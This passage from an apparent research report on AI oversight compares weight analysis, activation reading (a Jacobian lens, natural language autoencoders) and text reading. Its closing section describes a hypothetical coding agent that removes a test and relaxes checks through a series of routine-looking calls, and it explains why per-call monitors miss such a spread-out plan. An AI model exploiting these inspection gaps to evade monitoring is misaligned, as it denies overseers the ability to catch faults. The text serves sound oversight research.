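- Some lists make no sense to a human reader, and the researchers don't know why.
- It finds almost nothing in the first third of the layers, which may be a fact about the model or a fault of the lens.

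The lens doesn't show how concepts are related, which would be a serious problem when inspecting the coding agent. If it showed "users", "tests" and "pass", the agent might have stored the belief that users only care whether the tests pass, or it might equally be working out why users are complaining about tests that pass when they shouldn't.

The third premise of the worry also applies here. J_ℓ is an average over ordinary texts. It stays the same if the weights do, but it may describe an agent's activations less well after hundreds of pages of tool output. The experiment with the 27 transcripts is encouraging, but it is not a thorough check. Tools that separate what the context makes predictable from what is new, such as the Temporal Feature Analyzer, might help alongside the lens in long sessions.

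### Descriptions in whole sentences

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, avoid the restriction to single words. An autoencoder is a system that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. Here the compressed form is text:

h → a description in words → ĥ.

Training favours descriptions that let the second half of the system rebuild an activation ĥ close to the original h. Leaving out something important makes the rebuilt activation less accurate. A description trained this way could, in principle, express the difference between the two readings of "users", "tests" and "pass".

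*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* places these autoencoders among the most expressive tools for reading activations. They can describe relations that the Jacobian lens can't, but they require much more computation and can produce confabulations (plausible descriptions with no basis in the activations). The comparison includes no evidence from long contexts or from agents with memory, so developers shouldn't assume that the descriptions stay accurate there.

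Sheffield and colleagues also warn that if training pushes very hard for accurate reconstruction of the activations, the words can become a code for them instead of a description. The text could still look like English and allow a perfect reconstruction without meaning what a person takes it to mean. They therefore don't count the output of a strongly optimised autoencoder as readable when they calculate depth.

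These tools can therefore usefully supplement reading text, but they can't yet replace it. Taylor's summary of *Loss of Oversight* gives a similar assessment of methods that look inside models in general. Some companies have begun to use simple probes in their products, but more advanced tools are still too immature for broad use where safety depends on them.

### What each kind of inspection covers

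The following table compares the sources of gain across the three kinds of inspection, assuming the inspector has full access, including logs of everything that passes between the model and the rest of the system.

| Source of gain | Weight analysis | Activation reading | Text reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | Covers the mechanisms that process the material, not the material | Partly covers how the model represents the material, if the tool still works in a long session | Covers the material and any written reasoning |
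| External memory in text | Does not cover the notes | Partly covers the effect of a note, once the software has loaded it | Covers the notes, though not always their effect |
| Tools and scaffolds | Does not cover them | Partly covers the model's response to their results, not their own computing | Covers the calls, results and messages, and the program code |
| Continual learning stored as vectors | Does not cover the vectors | Partly covers their effect while the model uses them | Covers only the source documents, if someone kept them |
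| Continual learning stored in weights | Covers the new weights, if someone repeats the analysis | Partly covers the difference between the old and new copies | Covers only the training data, if someone kept it |
| A plan spread over many innocuous calls | Does not cover it | Covers one call at a time | Covers every call, but may miss the connection |

The entries for text are strongest in the first three rows, where the weights stay frozen and the learning stays in language. In the next two rows, an inspector has to rely on less mature methods or on records of what the system learned from.

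No single method closes the gap in the last row. Suppose one call to the coding agent deletes a slow test, another relaxes a setting so that the program builds, and a third updates the documentation to match. Each change is routine, but together they might remove the only check that would have caught a serious fault. Findings about the weights don't describe any particular series of calls. Activations last only as long as the call that produced them, so a reading of one call may contain nothing unusual. A person who reads the text call by call could reasonably approve all three.

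Suspicious combinations of calls are hard to find because there are so many combinations to check. A project with 1,000 calls contains more than 166 million groups of three. The search is somewhat easier because separate calls share no activations unless the system stores them. If one call makes a plan and others carry it out, the plan has to pass through something the system has stored, such as a note, a message or a change to the code. An inspector with a complete log has some chance of finding it. But the calls all use the same weights, so several might also tend toward the same behavior without communicating, and the log would then contain no plan to find.

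Detecting such a plan would probably require combining methods. A monitor could trace each part of the codebase through all the calls that changed it, and use activation readings to decide which calls to examine more closely. The company could also test the finished program, for example by running the original tests, including the deleted one.
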